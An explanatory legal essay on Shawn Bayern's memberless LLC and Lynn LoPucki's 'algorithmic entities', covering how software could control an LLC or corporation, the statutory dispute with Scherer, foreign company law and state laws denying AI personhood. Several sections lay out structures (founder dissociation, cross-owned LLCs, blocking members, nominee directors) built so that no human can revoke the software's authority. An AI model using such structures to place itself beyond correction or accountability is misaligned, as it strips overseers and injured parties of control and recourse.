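# Memberless LLCs and algorithmic entities: Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki on companies run by software

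## What is a memberless LLC, and why would software need one?

A memberless LLC is a limited liability company that continues to exist after its last owner leaves. An LLC is an ordinary American business form that normally has at least one owner. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University and former software developer, argued that American law lets an LLC continue without owners, and that a computer program could then run it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed that software can control a company but warned that such companies would be dangerous. LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as a legal entity whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm, as long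 as that human can no longer change it.

### Software as property

Under US law, a computer program is property and cannot hold title to a house, sign a lease or appear as a party in court. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on who may act for whom, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Bayern 2016, *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*). On that view, a program that malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, has the same legal consequences for its user as any other broken tool.

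For most software this causes no difficulty. A shop's ordering system may accept thousands of orders a day, and each resulting contract belongs to the shop. But LoPucki points out that a program acting for no person or company has no property of its own and no legal way to hold a human to a bargain.

Human beings have those abilities, and so do legal entities, which LoPucki defines as anyone or anything that the law recognizes as a legal actor. Corporations, partnerships, LLCs, trusts, estates and government agencies qualify. Animals, trees and corporate groups do not, although each company within a group does. Bayern calls treating organizations as if they were individuals a "convenient abstraction". Without it, courts would need separate rules for how a partnership owns land, how an LLC defends a lawsuit, and so on. The abstraction also means that a seller or a judge can usually deal with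 a company without asking how it reaches its decisions, and Bayern's proposal depends on this.

### What an LLC is

The owners of an LLC are called members, and they can be humans or other legal entities. Members are generally not liable for the company's debts, but they remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves. They can run the business directly, much as partners do, in a member-managed LLC, or leave that to managers in a manager-managed one.

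Setting one up is easy. The organizer files a certificate with a state government, with basic facts such as the company's name, its address and an agent who can receive court papers. A separate contract, the operating agreement, sets how the company is governed. Bayern (2019) notes in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that this agreement is generally a private document that the organizer does not have to file.

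An operating agreement can contain almost anything. In a short summary for lawyers, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern notes that an LLC could copy the structure of the US government, with a two-chamber board, an executive and a separate body of adjudicators. An agreement could also tie rights and duties to a program's output. Some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and no human involved follows in detail, and the results bind everyone if the agreement makes them binding. An agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program determines would go only a little further.

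That step alone does not make the software independent. By default, a sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time, revoking the software's authority, and can take the company's earnings. This is why there is interest in an LLC with no members, which has no owner who could revoke that authority.

An LLC can temporarily have no members even when no software is involved. Bayern's example is an LLC that holds a family's assets. When one parent dies, the operating agreement makes the surviving parent the sole member. When the second parent dies, certain children have thirty days to choose to become members. The company may have no members for up to thirty days, though it still owns the family's house and bank account. Few lawyers would find this alarming, but there is a dispute over whether such a gap can last forever.

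### A narrow kind of personhood

Bayern claims that a program in charge of such a company gets most of what legal personhood offers in private law (the law of contracts, property and civil wrongs). The word "personhood" suggests much more than he means. He takes his formal definition from Wesley Hohfeld, a legal theorist who in 1917 classified the basic relations that law creates between parties. For Bayern, a legal person is anything to which the law can ascribe at least one of those relations, such as a right, a duty or a power.

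An entity needs only one legal ability to be a legal person, and different legal persons have different sets of abilities. Bayern observes that two corporations cannot marry and two humans cannot merge. He focuses on the basic abilities to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, employ someone, or act as someone's agent.

The definition does not require a mind. In his book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says the method would work for a simple program, a fully intelligent one, or even an animal, as long as a court can verify the system's state. He counts this as an advantage because the method can be used without first settling questions about consciousness or who deserves rights. His argument, if it succeeds, therefore has no bearing on the software's moral status. A company that operates an automated escrow service (holding money until both sides of a deal have performed)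 would be as much a legal person as one controlled by a highly intelligent machine.

Bayern also sets aside companies' constitutional rights, because he regards their extent as a separate question of constitutional interpretation. His argument depends only on the private-law abilities. LoPucki, however, counts among an algorithmic entity's rights several that American courts have recognized for companies under the Constitution, including freedom of speech, freedom from unreasonable searches and the right to spend money on political campaigns.

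Strictly speaking, the legal person is the company, not the program. Bayern concedes that a robot cannot buy a house in its own name. The LLC would buy it and be named on the deed, while the robot would be, in his phrase, "inhabiting" the company. His claim is about the arrangement's practical effect.

### From the ownerless company to Bitcoin

Lawyers considered companies without owners long before software could run them. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, traces the German debate to a 1915 article by Max Hachenburg. A German company could lose its only member by acquiring that member's shares, for instance by inheriting them when the member died. Hachenburg held that the company could then continue indefinitely without members, but most German writers since have held that it could do so only for a transitional period.

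The best-known American version is a story the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen told in 1986, which Reyes (2021) retells in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. An entrepreneur called Rupert Personless and some partners found Personless Corporation to make small widgets. The company grows and sells shares to the public, and professional managers take over as the founders retire. It then buys back all of its outstanding shares, so it has no owners, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen's point was that these changes make little difference in law. The corporation can still enforce its contracts and must still perform them, and it still gives to local charities. He meant the story as a way of thinking about ordinary corporations, and wanted to show that a company resembles an intelligent machine more than it resembles a person.

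Bayern turned the thought experiment into a plan. He was prompted by Bitcoin and by a debate between two scholars of partnership law, Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner, over whether a partnership can survive with a single partner. Bayern asked why a partnership that can do without co-owners needs any owner at all, and why an LLC should need one.

A holder of digital money might send the same coin to two people. A bank prevents this by keeping the one authoritative record of who has what. Bitcoin, which a programmer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto developed between 2007 and 2009, replaces the bank's record with one that many computers maintain together. Participants earn the right to add entries by using computing power on an otherwise pointless task. If two versions of the record conflict, the version with the most computing power behind it prevails. Anyone who knows the secret cryptographic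 key to some bitcoins can spend them.

Banks have to verify their customers, so a bank account is held in the name of a human or legal entity. Automated trading programs were moving enormous sums well before 2014, but from other parties' accounts. Bayern's argument rests mostly on the fact that a program can hold a Bitcoin key, which lets it take payment, keep the proceeds and pay its own bills. His first example was a program that stores backups of customers' data and pays for the disk space it uses. Bitcoin made this arrangement convenient and legal, but Bayern did not think it strictly necessary, since a bank could in principle open accounts for anyone who knew a passcode.

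### The vending machines

Bayern's more striking example extends beyond the internet to software that operates a network of vending machines. The software cannot carry a machine into a railway station or fill it with drinks, but it can offer to pay someone who will, check that the person has done the job, and send the money in bitcoins. Drink sales then pay for the next delivery and, in time, for another machine. Bayern says that, for the software, human labor is one more input to production, like disk space or network bandwidth.

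The essay does not explain how the software would check the work. A machine that counts its own stock would help, but a dishonest supplier could presumably fool it. LoPucki, who retells the example, thought a simple algorithm might be enough for a business like this. He thought it could run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, support itself within months and continue for years, until circumstances changed in a way it could not handle. For a complex business, he had in mind something like IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy would cost $500,000 to $1 million. Those were 2018 figures, and he expected them to fall.

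Bitcoin lets the software pay a supplier, but the software has no standing to sue if the supplier never delivers. A customer hurt by a falling machine could try to sue the designer or whoever keeps the system running. Bayern thought that either might be liable for negligence, but he described the law's response to software without any legal structure as "murky". If an LLC owns the machines, the company can sign the supply contract and be sued, and it has an official address for court papers.

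Even then, someone has to respond if the company is sued. Bayern admitted in 2014 that software probably could not work out how to do this. It might be programmed to hire a lawyer. In the 2019 essay he added a simpler remedy, which is that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer at the start, with power only to defend the company.

### Why anyone would build one

Bayern first argued that people could have various motives for creating a profitable business and then giving up all claim to it. Some programmers would do it for the technical challenge. Others would like a service that charges only what it costs to run, and future customers might contribute the starting money because they expected lower prices. He pointed out that many grocery stores are cooperatives, many hospitals are nonprofit, and many financial institutions belong to their customers. He conceded that a selfish developer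 has little reason to set up an LLC, because it would not protect developers from liability for their own negligence.

These answers show that someone might build such a business, but they do not show much demand. The later work gives a better reason, which is that a founder may want to promise that nobody, including the founder, will interfere with a set of rules once it is running. In one of Bayern's examples, a philanthropist might prefer an algorithm that awards grants on fixed criteria to a foundation whose future staff could be corrupt or incompetent. In another, a publisher might want to assure its authors that an independent program will decide who may reuse their work. The 2017 paper's example is a permanent digital archive whose founder does not trust individuals to look after it. The last member's departure is what makes the LLC useful for these purposes, because a founder who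 stayed on as sole member could break the promise. It is unclear whether donors and publishers would trust unattended software more than people, and Bayern himself mentions the risk that someone hacks the algorithm or that it becomes outdated.

### Why one state could be enough

LLC law varies by state, but a memberless LLC formed in a state that tolerates it could probably operate in other states too. Under the internal affairs doctrine, an entity's internal governance follows the law of the place where it was formed, wherever it operates. The US Supreme Court described the doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) as recognizing that "only one State should have the authority" over a corporation's internal affairs.

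Suppose one state's statute lets an LLC continue without members and the neighboring state's statute does not. A founder forms the vending-machine company in the first state and places the machines in the second. A landlord there, wanting to escape a lease, argues that a company without members cannot exist. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the local court would apply the first state's law, which makes the company valid. If a machine injures a passer-by, the second state's negligence law applies, because the injury is not an internal affair. The company would ordinarily have to register in the second state as a foreign LLC, but Bayern notes that registration does not normally alter its internal arrangements. Companies often fail to register, and the main penalty is that they cannot sue in that state's courts until they do.

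So Bayern could write that the permission of "just a single state" would be sufficient. The doctrine determines which law a court applies, but it doesn't establish that any state has given permission. It does make memberless companies much harder to rule out, because an opponent has to be right about every state's statute. LoPucki argues that an entity can choose its governing law from almost anywhere in the world, and he draws a much darker conclusion.

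### The exchange between the two authors

Bayern's first essay appeared online in April 2014. The longer *Implications* article followed in 2015 and appeared again in a European journal in 2016. The 2017 paper with five European scholars looked for equivalents in German, Swiss and British law. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* was published in 2018. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, published in June 2019, replied to critics, chiefly the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who had argued that courts would refuse to accept a company without members. It quoted LoPucki's warning about human survival but left the benefits and dangers for later work. Bayern discussed them in *Autonomous Organizations* in 2021, which includes a section on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In July 2026 Florida State University College of Law announced a further article by Bayern, "Autonomous Organizations and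 the Decline of Anthropocentric Law", in the journal *Laws*.

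## How can software be put in control of a company?

In Bayern's method, a founder forms an LLC, has it adopt an operating agreement that gives effect to a program's decisions, transfers the program and its equipment to the company, and then leaves. Bayern (2021) says in his book chapter *In the Company of Robots* that any existing natural or legal person can be the founder, so an LLC already run by software could set up another one.

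### An escrow service in four steps

Bayern gives an algorithmic escrow agent as one example of a business that needs no new technology. Suppose a programmer has written one, and a buyer sends it the price of some goods in bitcoins. If the courier's records show delivery by an agreed date, the program pays the seller and keeps a small fee. Otherwise it refunds the buyer. As long as the programmer owns the program, each escrow contract is legally the programmer's, and the programmer is the one obliged to pay out.

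The programmer begins by filing a certificate with a state and becoming the sole member of a new company, Escrow LLC. Nobody today doubts that an LLC can have a single member, but Bayern points out that lawyers were once much less comfortable with one-person companies. In 1938 a writer in the *Harvard Law Review* complained that the corporation statutes, on a fair reading, did not seem to provide for them. At this stage Escrow LLC is a legal person, but the programmer controls it completely.

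Next, the programmer adopts the operating agreement, which requires the company to take the actions the program determines, subject to any conditions the programmer adds. Escrow LLC then makes a contract when the program accepts a deposit and performs it when the program releases the money. As sole member, the programmer could still cancel this arrangement the next day.

The programmer then signs over the server, the copyright in the code and the bitcoins to the LLC. LLCs can own both physical and intangible property, so this is an ordinary transfer. A founder who kept the copyright or the server could demand a license fee or switch the program off, regardless of the operating agreement. A programmer who has seen the keys to the company's bitcoins could still use them after the transfer, so the program needs new keys that only it holds.

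Finally, the programmer gives up membership, a step known in the statutes as dissociation. Nobody then has a member's power to amend the agreement, withdraw the profits or dismiss the program. Escrow LLC still owns the server and the money, and the operating agreement still ties the company's actions to the program's output. Bayern and his critics disagree mainly about whether an LLC can lawfully survive this last step.

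### Why the software need not be intelligent

This method relies mainly on the operating agreement. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* describes agreements as "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that they have the same structure. Both are sets of rules that determine what happens in given circumstances. For example, a farmer and a miller might agree in March to trade wheat at the June 1 market price. They don't yet know that price, but they have agreed to be bound by a number that a process outside their contract will produce.

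For everything a company does, its operating agreement can identify a process and make the results the company's own acts. Bayern and colleagues put this most generally, writing that an agreement can adopt "the state or actions of arbitrary physical systems" as the acts of a legal entity. A company could, in principle, buy ice whenever a certain thermometer passes thirty degrees.

Bayern's condition that a court can verify the system's state draws on economists' work on contracts. The escrow program easily meets this condition if it logs each deposit and payment. If a program kept no records, or ran in two copies that gave different answers, a judge could not tell what the company had decided.

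The algorithm that controls a company does not need to be intelligent. Bayern notes that it does not even have to be software, since people could carry out a written procedure by hand. A payment made by a crude program binds Escrow LLC as much as one made by a more intelligent program, though the more intelligent program would probably keep the company in business longer.

### Scholz's objection

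A court can enforce an agreement only if it can tell what the parties agreed to. An operating agreement to "do whatever the program determines" might be too indefinite. Bayern takes this objection from the work of Lauren Scholz, a colleague at Florida State, although she did not write about LLCs. Her *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) examines contracts in which an algorithm determines some of the terms.

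Scholz distinguishes algorithms that negotiate a contract from algorithms that fill a gap the parties have left in one. Bayern's operating agreement is closer to gap-filling. Scholz thinks contract law can mostly handle gap-filling, because agreements to pay a future market price already work that way. But she warns that algorithms may encourage people to leave very broad gaps, and that courts may have to rely on existing doctrines about incomplete contracts and illusory ones (in which a party has not really promised anything). She has more serious doubts about "black box" algorithms, whose decisions nobody can usefully understand in advance. When such an algorithm negotiates a contract, she finds only a "tenuous" case for enforcing the contract under current doctrine.

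Bayern replies that modern contract law enforces agreements far more indefinite than this one, and that the founder can make the agreement as definite as necessary. For Escrow LLC, the second answer seems enough. The agreement can specify one version of the code and permit it only to accept deposits, pay sellers and refund buyers. That answer works less well for a general-purpose AI model told to run a business, because a precise list of permitted actions would defeat the purpose of using such a model. In that case, Bayern has to rely on the courts' tolerance for vague agreements.

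The objection usually comes from a party who wants to get out of a bargain, and the operating agreement has no such party once the founder has left. An outsider might still raise it, such as a seller who argues that the program never had authority to refund the buyer.

Scholz's own solution would help Bayern's argument. She proposes that courts treat some algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them, so that a company counts as having authorized or ratified the contracts its algorithm makes. Escrow LLC would then be bound to its customers even if its program were a black box. But she wants this rule partly because it would give companies a reason to understand and monitor their algorithms, and a company with no people inside it has nobody to do this.

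### Two LLCs that own each other

Bayern also offers two ways to get nearly the same result if a court requires every LLC to have a member. One is cross-ownership, in which the programmer forms two companies, Escrow LLC and Partner LLC, whose operating agreements defer to the program. Each company then admits the other as a member. When the programmer leaves both, each company's only member is the other.

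By default, Partner LLC could now rewrite Escrow LLC's operating agreement, as any sole member could. Because Partner LLC can act only as the program directs, the program could revise its own instructions. A founder who wants the rules to stay fixed would have to restrict amendments in both agreements.

Corporation statutes often stop companies from voting shares they hold in each other, because directors could use those shares to keep themselves in office. Bayern finds no such rule in the typical LLC statute, and adds that neither company would need to vote anyway. LoPucki doubts Bayern's claim that LLCs can exist without members under New York's statute or the uniform act. But he accepts that the pair of companies, which he calls a "dyad", works under both, so he agrees with Bayern that software can control an LLC.

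### A thousand members who cannot act

The other fallback keeps human members but leaves them practically powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and scattered geographically and socially. Each receives a small payment for joining and an assurance that membership carries little or no personal risk. The operating agreement lets the program run the business, and any new business decision or amendment requires 990 members to take part and agree. The founder then pays twenty members a little more to promise to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 yes votes, ten fewer than the agreement requires.

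Older corporate law would have made it harder to put software in control of a company, because it required annual shareholder meetings and courts scrutinized private voting agreements. LLC statutes ordinarily require no meetings, and modern statutes expressly permit voting agreements even in corporations. According to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law*, nothing in the mandatory rules for LLCs entitles members to significant power or to the company's profits.

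The example is deliberately extreme, and Bayern thinks four people who support the project would probably be enough. They would all remain members, require unanimous consent for any interference with the algorithm, and sign contracts promising not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. One loyal member could then block the other three. Even a sole member could be restrained to some extent, because the uniform act allows an operating agreement to require an outsider's approval for amendments.

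Many LLC statutes let a court dissolve a deadlocked company at a member's request, so if a company has 1,000 members, any of them could sue. Bayern answers that judges very rarely grant such requests. He cites a New York appeals court that would dissolve an LLC for deadlock only if the company could not operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. That test would be hard to meet against an escrow service that is working as its agreement intended. Still, this arrangement is less secure than cross-ownership, which leaves no human member to sue.

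### LoPucki's corporation without a board

Bayern confined his method mainly to LLCs. LoPucki quotes him as calling it "impossible to create an autonomous corporation", because corporations must have boards of directors and directors must be natural persons. The footnotes to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law* qualify this by pointing out that shareholders can agree to do without a board under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that more than half of the states have adopted. But the act still requires a corporation to have shareholders, and a sole shareholder could probably revoke the agreement.

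LoPucki argued that the human board is only a default rule in Delaware too. The state's corporation statute calls for a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's own certificate of incorporation, and several other scholars had read it as allowing a corporation with no board. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation in 2016, with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. Delaware granted the charter. LoPucki then filed the annual tax report online without naming a director, and the state accepted his payment. In August 2017 the state's website still showed the corporation in good standing.

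This is evidence that Delaware's registry officials will accept a corporation with an LLC in place of a board. It is weaker evidence that such a corporation is valid, because no court examined it. LoPucki himself notes that Delaware law requires these annual reports to list at least one director, without explaining how a company that has no directors should comply. The good standing might therefore reflect the design of an online form more than anyone's considered view of the law. No algorithm ran BA 230 Corporation, so the experiment tested only whether an artificial entity could take the board's place.

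LoPucki describes two hypothetical Delaware corporations, Parent and Subsidiary, that manage each other under the control of one algorithm. Subsidiary issues all its shares to Parent. Parent issues none, which he thinks is allowed because he finds nothing in the Delaware statute that requires a corporation to issue shares. The one weak point he sees is that a founder or the founder's creditors might later claim Parent and remove the algorithm, because a few courts have held that the people who set up a corporation may own it even if it never issued stock. To prevent this, he would have another company act as founder, renounce any ownership and then dissolve, so that nobody is left to make the claim.

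For corporations under the Model Act, LoPucki makes the sole shareholder a second entity controlled by the same algorithm. That entity can eliminate the board on its own and take over the board's powers. This deals with the obstacle in Bayern's footnotes, because the software also controls the shareholder that could revoke the arrangement. LoPucki builds partnerships in a similar way, with artificial entities as the partners.

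Where a company does need human directors, LoPucki thinks an algorithm could control them through a company that owns the voting shares. The law requires directors to use their own judgment about what is best for the corporation, but there is a large trade in "nominee directors" who do as their clients tell them. He cites a report that two people were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. In Delaware, the holder of a majority of the shares can generally replace a disobedient director immediately, by written consent. This route depends on finding cooperative people, but LoPucki gives good reason to think they are easy to find.

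### What the founder and the company still owe

These arrangements change who governs a company internally, but they do not exempt it from other law. Bayern stresses that regulators can still impose prohibitions on the LLC, that people can sue it, and that the state can seek to dissolve it. If a state requires escrow agents to hold a license, Escrow LLC needs one too.

Suppose a bug makes the program pay a seller whose goods never arrived. The buyer can sue Escrow LLC for breach of contract, and if nobody responds, the court can enter a default judgment. Collecting the money could be harder, because only the program holds the keys to it. In his first essay, Bayern suggested that a court might enforce a judgment against an unwilling autonomous system by breaking into the computer it runs on and seizing the keys. He also proposed that states could offer perpetual autonomous LLCs, which would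 have to pay a yearly fee, provide a digital way to receive court papers, and satisfy any judgments against them to keep operating.

The buyer might also sue the programmer, because an LLC does not shield people from liability for their own wrongs. A programmer who carelessly released faulty code could be liable for negligence even after leaving the company. Bayern suggested that future statutes might treat harm caused by an LLC's software as the company's wrong alone, to encourage developers to use LLCs. Victims would then depend on the company's assets for compensation.

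LoPucki thinks founders have more to gain from leaving than this suggests. A founder might give the algorithm a general goal, such as maximizing financial returns, and let it choose the means. If it then directs a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended that crime, and might have to bring a lesser charge of recklessly launching the algorithm. He reports that most commentators expect many cases in which no one is held responsible for launching such a system, because its behavior was too unpredictable. This is compatible with Bayern's point about negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent. But a negligence claim usually depends on harm that the designer could have foreseen, which is easy to show for a bug in a simple escrow program and much harder for software that learns and finds its own methods.

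## Would the law let such a company exist?

Whether Escrow LLC survives its founder's departure depends on how the state's LLC statute treats a company with no members. The American dispute mostly concerns New York's statute and the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model act that several states have adopted. The interpretations below apply to the statutes as they stood in 2019.

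### The ninety-day rule

Under section 701(a)(3) of RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. If the programmer left Escrow LLC on March 1 and nobody joined, the company would dissolve at the end of May.

Bayern argues that the operating agreement can remove this deadline. Company statutes contain mandatory rules, which bind everyone, and default rules, which apply unless the parties choose otherwise. Section 105(c) of RULLCA lists the mandatory rules, including some on dissolution, but not the ninety-day rule. The official comment on the dissolution section supports him, since it treats everything there as a default except dissolution by a court or state officials. On this reading, the founder could change ninety days to ninety years or drop the limit.

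New York's section 701(a)(4) starts with a stricter rule, that an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members". As Bayern and colleagues quote it, the section then makes an exception for a gap of 180 days or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Bayern's example in the *Implications* article was a period of a million years. A judge might reply that a period is supposed to end, and that the legislature meant to give a company time to find a new member.

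Bayern considers Virginia the clearest case. Its statute expressly covers an LLC that "has no members as of the commencement of its existence", and he finds that it sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. North Carolina deleted its requirement of "one or more initial members". Such provisions serve "shelf" companies, which lawyers set up in advance and keep until a client needs one. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from a business run by software, but these provisions make it hard to argue that an LLC without members is a contradiction in terms.

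### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer argued that an LLC must have members, first in blog posts in 2017 and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), an article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer concluded, in words that Bayern quotes, that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless."

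Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a rule that directly addresses the situation. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and section 701 plainly lets an LLC go without members temporarily. Bayern asks how a definition that permits a gap of 180 days can determine the longest gap allowed. He also cites a drafting rule that the Uniform Law Commission, which writes the model acts, has followed since 1953: "Do not include substantive provisions in a definition."

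The same argument had already come up in Hillman and Weidner's debate over one-partner partnerships. Hillman argued that one partner was not enough, because the uniform partnership act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons. Weidner, who had been the act's official reporter, replied that Hillman was turning a definition into an extra rule on dissolution, when the act already had three articles on how partnerships break up.

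Scherer's other textual arguments are weaker. He reads RULLCA as requiring every LLC to be run by either members or managers. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC, including one with no members, fits one description or the other. At first he also took the words "him or her", which New York's statute uses for a manager, to mean that managers must be human. But companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and in the later article Scherer called the pronouns only a "legislative Freudian slip".

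They also disagree about what dissolution does. Scherer relied on a 1934 New York decision that described it as a corporation's "utter extinction". Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed that decision the next year, and that under modern statutes a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs. The company can still sue, and the winding up can take years and be run by people who aren't members. Software might therefore control even a dissolved company. Scherer would then gain less by winning the argument, but Bayern still wouldn't get what he wants, because a company that is winding up is supposed to finish its business and not take on more.

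Scherer's broader objection is that courts would find the result absurd, even if the text permits it. Bayern answers with an example in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company and go to court. Bayern asks what dissolving the company would achieve. It seems unfair to give the seller both the house and the money, and it is unclear what legal wrong the neighbors have suffered. If the company were an online service, it might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected. He adds that lawyers once doubted one-person companies too.

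The example favors Bayern because the neighbors have lost nothing. A state official who wanted to close the company, or a founder's heirs who wanted its assets, would have a better reason to sue. The gaps in membership that the statutes allow also have ordinary explanations, such as shelf companies and estates. Quite possibly no legislature considered a permanent business with no owners, and a judge who reads statutes by their purpose could refuse to extend a temporary exception to cover one. Bayern says he would abandon a literal reading if it led to bad results, so his disagreement with Scherer is partly about whether this result is bad.

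Bayern has the stronger textual argument, especially under RULLCA, whose drafters made some dissolution rules mandatory but not this one. Scherer's argument from the law's purpose remains plausible, and it is stronger in New York, where the statute uses the word "period". Neither Bayern nor LoPucki cites a court ruling on an LLC run by software, so both sides are predicting what judges would do.

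The dispute over memberless LLCs matters much less than its length suggests, because even LoPucki, who shares Scherer's doubts about the memberless reading, accepts cross-ownership. Each of the two LLCs is the other's member, so the ninety-day rule for memberless companies never applies. Scherer's definition doesn't rule this out either, because an LLC counts as a "person". A judge could still object to the purpose of such a pair, but couldn't rely on the rules for memberless companies to do so.

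Bayern also makes the cruder point that the law would be hard to enforce. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would first have to discover that an LLC had no members, and a dishonest promoter could name a false member. This may well be true, but difficulty of enforcement is not evidence that the company would be lawful.

### Other countries

Company law elsewhere is less permissive. LoPucki chose eight jurisdictions for their variety and examined the type of company in each that would suit software best, under the law as of 2018. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders from the start, although these could be other companies. They differed on circular ownership and on whether a human had to be involved.

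| Type of company | Does the law ban circular ownership? | Required human role |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | Weakly | None |
| UK company | Yes | One director, who need not run the company |
| Chinese LLC | No | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | No | One director |
| Japanese LLC | No | One representative |
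| Indian limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | One managing director |

So in five of the eight jurisdictions, a company's controllers had to act through humans. LoPucki thinks this matters less than it seems to, because outside Switzerland and China he regards the required humans as mere agents who give the authorities someone to hold accountable. India's designated partners, for example, file documents and are liable for penalties, but the statute gives them no independent say in the business. In every jurisdiction except China, the owners could also replace their representatives at will.

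LoPucki suggests several ways around the membership requirement. Two local companies could own each other, except in the United Kingdom and Switzerland. An ownerless company from a more permissive jurisdiction could own the local one, or companies in several countries could own one another in a circle. If none of these worked, a human could hold the shares and follow the software's instructions, but that person might disobey or reveal the arrangement.

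Bayern and colleagues studied three of these countries in more detail in 2017. In Germany, most writers accept a memberless company only as a transitional stage, and some say that any transaction that would leave a company without members is void. The most practical objection is that nobody would be left to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make them. But German law allows only humans to be directors, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld a similar restriction.

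Bayern and colleagues say a German company's sole member must be human, but LoPucki found that companies could be members in all eight jurisdictions. LoPucki is surely right, since German companies routinely own others. Cross-ownership might therefore work in Germany, with a human director who follows the software's instructions.

The section on Switzerland draws on work by one of the co-authors, Daniel Häusermann. Swiss corporations and LLCs cannot own all of their own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, which rules out both of Bayern's main methods. These companies also need human directors or managers. A director could let software run the business, but Swiss courts might then hold the director liable for the software's decisions as if the director had made them. The shareholders could promise to cover any such liability.

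Häusermann considers the Swiss foundation more promising, because it never has members. It is a fund that someone dedicates to a purpose, such as maintaining a public garden. Software could do the foundation's work, and an automated archive for the public would probably qualify. A foundation that existed only to keep a program running might not, because it would benefit nobody. Even a valid foundation needs human trustees, normally at least three, and remains under permanent government supervision, so its founder could not guarantee that humans would be unable to interfere.

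British companies need at least one human director. Bayern and colleagues conclude that software therefore cannot run one on its own. LoPucki thinks the software could appoint two companies as additional directors and outvote the human. In 2015 Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors that would prevent this once in force, but it was still not in effect in 2017.

In Britain, software could have more control in a limited liability partnership, a form LoPucki's table leaves out. The partnership needs two members but no board, and both members can be companies. They could agree to adopt a program's decisions as the partnership's own and do little more than approve the partnership's accounts. Bayern and colleagues consider this arrangement fairly orthodox, but they consider it more speculative that both members could then leave.

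### Two later responses

Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, accepts Bayern's construction but thinks the law should go further. The Restatement of Agency calls computer programs instruments, but only "at present". One of its illustrations is a dog that fetches beer from a liquor store on its owner's account. Powell compares the dog to an automated system that follows a fixed routine, and argues that software able to handle unexpected situations is autonomous enough to be a person in its own right. That argument depends on the contested moral claim that autonomous judgment is enough for personhood.

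As a fallback, Powell proposes that agency law recognize the LLC that the software controls. This is a much smaller change, because an LLC is already a legal person. Yet Powell concedes that a court might look past the form and see a computer program "masquerading as a legal person".

Powell also notes, as Bayern had, that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes to prevent all this. A rule that every LLC must have a member would prevent memberless LLCs but still allow cross-ownership. To stop both, a state would need something closer to the Swiss rules, which ban circular ownership and require a human manager.

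Reyes objects to treating all such companies alike. She argues that the law should consider how each system works and the setting in which people use it. Bayern's method gives the same legal form to an escrow program and a general-purpose AI model. Under Reyes's approach, the two might deserve different rights and duties even if both had valid LLCs. Her approach is more useful to a legislature than to a judge, who has to apply a statute that draws no such distinction.

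She also reports that several states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that run entirely on computer code. Vermont created a type of LLC based on blockchain, the kind of shared record Bitcoin uses, in 2018, and Wyoming passed a law on "decentralized autonomous organizations" in 2021. These laws make it harder to call software governance absurd. But they were written for groups of members who make decisions together through shared software, so they do little to settle whether a company can have no members.

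### Laws against AI personhood

Other state legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. Since 2022, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious, or take related steps, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of the bills have nearly identical wording. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

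Idaho's 2022 law was the first to deny AI personhood. It provides that artificial intelligence, animals, the environment and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. A Tennessee bill became law in April 2026, and FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, summarizes it as excluding AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" throughout the state code.

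These laws probably don't prevent either memberless LLCs or cross-ownership, because in both arrangements the LLC is the legal person and the software is its property. Idaho can deny personhood to a program and still grant it to the company that owns the program. Tennessee's definition should prevent software from being a member or manager wherever the LLC statute requires a "person", but Bayern's method doesn't make it either one. Instead, the operating agreement ties the company's actions to the program's output.

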